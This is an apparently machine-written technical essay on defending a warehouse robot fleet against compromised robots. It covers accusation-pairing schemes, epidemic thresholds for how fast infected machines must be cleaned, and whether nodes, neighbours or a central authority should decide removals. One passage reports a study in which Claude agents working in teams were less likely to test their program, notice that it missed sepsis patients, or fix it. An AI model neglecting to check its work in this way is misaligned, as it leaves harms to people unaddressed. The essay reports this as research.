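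*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues, 2023) achieves the same limit on the loss of honest robots without requiring any robot to leave. Robots send signed accusations through the whole swarm. If honest robots accuse only compromised ones, every accusation involves at least one compromised robot. Each robot then runs the same algorithm, which selects as many accusations as possible without using any robot twice, and blocks both robots in every selected pair. The number of honest robots blocked therefore can't exceed the number of compromised ones. A blocked honest robot keeps working and passing on messages, but the others ignore its own observations.

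The method can miss attackers that too few robots have observed. If only robot 6 has seen robots 7 and 8 misbehave, and no other robot has exchanged accusations with them, the algorithm can pair robot 6 with only one of them and misses the other. The method blocks every attacker only if the accusations connect each group of compromised robots to at least as many honest ones.

In a simulation with 200 honest robots and 100 compromised ones tracking a moving target, the honest robots blocked all the attackers within about 400 steps, but because of the pairing they also ignored 100 of the honest robots. The older filter W-MSR did worse. It stopped information about the target from spreading when set to tolerate 100 attackers, and it never removed the attackers' influence when set to tolerate 15.

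These results depend on honest robots never making false accusations. Wardega and colleagues based accusations on physical rules, such as whether a robot's message seems to have travelled faster than the radio network allows. A detector that compares a robot's driving with a prediction produces false alarms, so two honest robots could be paired as accuser and accused, and the limit on honest losses would no longer hold.

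### How fast operators have to clean

When malware spreads between machines, the network's integrity also depends on how quickly operators clean each one. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if machines $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 otherwise. An infected machine infects each healthy neighbour at a rate of $\beta$ per hour, and operators clean infected machines at a rate of $\delta$ per hour, so an infection lasts $1/\delta$ hours on average. If $x_i$ is the probability that machine $i$ is infected, then approximately

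$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \beta\,(1-x_i)\sum_j A_{ij}x_j - \delta x_i .$$

While infections are rare, $1-x_i$ is close to 1 and the equations reduce to $dx/dt = (\beta A-\delta I)x$. *Generalized individual-based epidemic model for vulnerability assessment of correlated scale-free complex networks* (2010) analyses this form. Its solutions are sums of terms that grow or shrink at the rates $\beta\lambda-\delta$, one for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $A$. All of them shrink if the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$, satisfies

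$$\delta > \beta\lambda_1 .$$

The condition also works when many machines are infected, because the factor $1-x_i$ can only slow the spread. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) writes the condition as $\beta/\delta < 1/\lambda_1$, where $1/\lambda_1$ is the "epidemic threshold".

*Thresholds for virus spread on networks* shows that $\lambda_1=d$ if every machine has $d$ links. Each warehouse robot has four links. At 0.05 infections per link per hour, an infected robot starts about $0.05\times 4=0.2$ new infections per hour, or one every five hours. The cleaning rate must exceed 0.2 per hour, so an infection must last less than five hours on average, including the time it takes to notice it.

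| Average time until cleaning | New infections per infected robot | Early trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2 | Halves every 52 minutes |
| 4 hours | 0.8 | Halves every 14 hours |
| 6 hours | 1.2 | Doubles every 21 hours |

Just meeting the condition is a poor target, since an outbreak that takes 14 hours to halve can do a lot of damage.

Highly connected machines make the condition stricter. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that $\lambda_1$ can't exceed the number of links on the best-connected machine, and that such hubs make epidemics easier to sustain. If all twenty robots also connect to one login server, and malware crosses those links at the same rate, $\lambda_1$ rises from 4 to 6.9 and cleaning must take less than 2.9 hours on average. If each robot instead linked to only two others, with no server, the limit would rise to ten hours, but the robots would exchange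 parameters more slowly and the fleet would take longer to learn.

The model assumes a fixed network, the same infection rate on every link and the same cleaning rate for every machine. It also assumes that neighbours' infections are independent and that a cleaned machine can be reinfected immediately. It leaves out an attacker who keeps breaking in from outside or who spreads the malware faster after noticing the clean-up. Chance also matters in a fleet of only twenty. Poisoned parameters don't follow the model at all, because they reach every neighbour in every round.

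*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the result to many other models of spread, in which the network's shape matters only through $\lambda_1$. But crossing the threshold doesn't always cause a large outbreak. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* gives the example of a ring of machines that become immune after recovery. The expected outbreak stays small even above the threshold, because recovered machines block the infection from spreading further. Engineers who fix the flaw while cleaning a robot get some of the same protection.

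### Who decides

A node can decide about itself fastest because it has its own logs and can act without a network connection. In Hammar and Stadler's system, each machine decides when to recover, but the program that makes this decision runs in a protected part of the machine that they assume the attacker can't enter. Without that protection, the node's decision is unreliable because malware can replace the program, as it did on the drones that Hicks and colleagues studied.

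Neighbours can instead vote on whether to remove a node, which needs no central machine and prevents a single compromised node from expelling a healthy one. Suppose a robot has to leave if three of its four neighbours vote against it, and 6 of the 20 robots, in random positions, are compromised. Each honest robot then has a 7% chance of having at least three compromised neighbours, so on average about one of the fourteen is at risk of wrongful removal. Each compromised robot has a 27% chance of having fewer than three honest neighbours, which would protect one or two of the six. Malware that spreads from neighbour to neighbour makes both problems worse because it creates clusters of compromised robots.

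*A study on certificate revocation in mobile ad hoc networks* examines a scheme in which the number of nodes able to accuse others falls over time, until the network can no longer expel malicious nodes promptly. The proposed remedy restores some nodes' right to accuse.

*A Regulation Enforcement Solution for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes how agents can boycott rule-breakers without a central authority. Once a detector flags some agents, every compliant agent trains on its own reward minus a multiple of the flagged agents' average reward, so it learns to keep resources away from them. In the experiments, at least 80% of the agents complied, and the boycott made compliance the better choice for the rest. This works on agents trained to seek reward, but an intruder who controls a robot doesn't care what reward it receives. In a team with one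 shared reward, a boycott would also hurt the agents that carry it out.

A central authority can compare evidence from the whole fleet, notice that ten alarms began with the same update, and count how many robots are already out of service. It also avoids the negotiations that Clulow and Moore describe as slow, resource-intensive and open to manipulation. But an attacker who takes it over can remove every healthy node, and nodes can't reach it if the network fails. Hammar and Stadler limit their central controller to dropping machines that stop reporting and adding new ones, while each machine decides about its own recovery. The controller runs on several computers so that it survives crashes, but their proof assumes that no attacker can compromise it.

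Having an authority doesn't help if nobody takes responsibility for using it. In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program, discover that it missed patients, or try to fix it after discovering this. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage.

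They then tried several ways of assigning responsibility. In one version, the manager named one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. Averaged over the models, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points compared with the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification raised the gain to 32 points. Four other measures didn't reliably close the gap: telling every programmer that they were personally responsible, making them report concerns to the manager, peer review, and a group chat.

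The evidence from the recommender task is weaker. The lead and the document together still left an 8-point gap with Opus 4.6, and diffusion of responsibility consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the agents were Claude models working towards a shared goal, and none was compromised.

In related work, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that any decision procedure that rules out diffusion of responsibility must be an "elected dictatorship", which selects one agent and lets it choose among all the options. Its definition of diffusion concerns who is to blame when several agents could each have prevented an outcome, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues measured whether agents in a team neglect harms they would prevent alone.

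A single decision-maker is also the most valuable target for an attacker. If robot 7 were the safety lead, it could clear itself and remove its neighbours. The warehouse's lead should therefore be a named person, with a deputy for each shift, and should work from a computer that the robots cannot reach. Any robot could still ignore a neighbour's updates for an hour on its own evidence, since a mistake would do little harm. Only the lead could take a robot off the floor, and a second person would have to approve any removal that could leave the honest robots without a majority.
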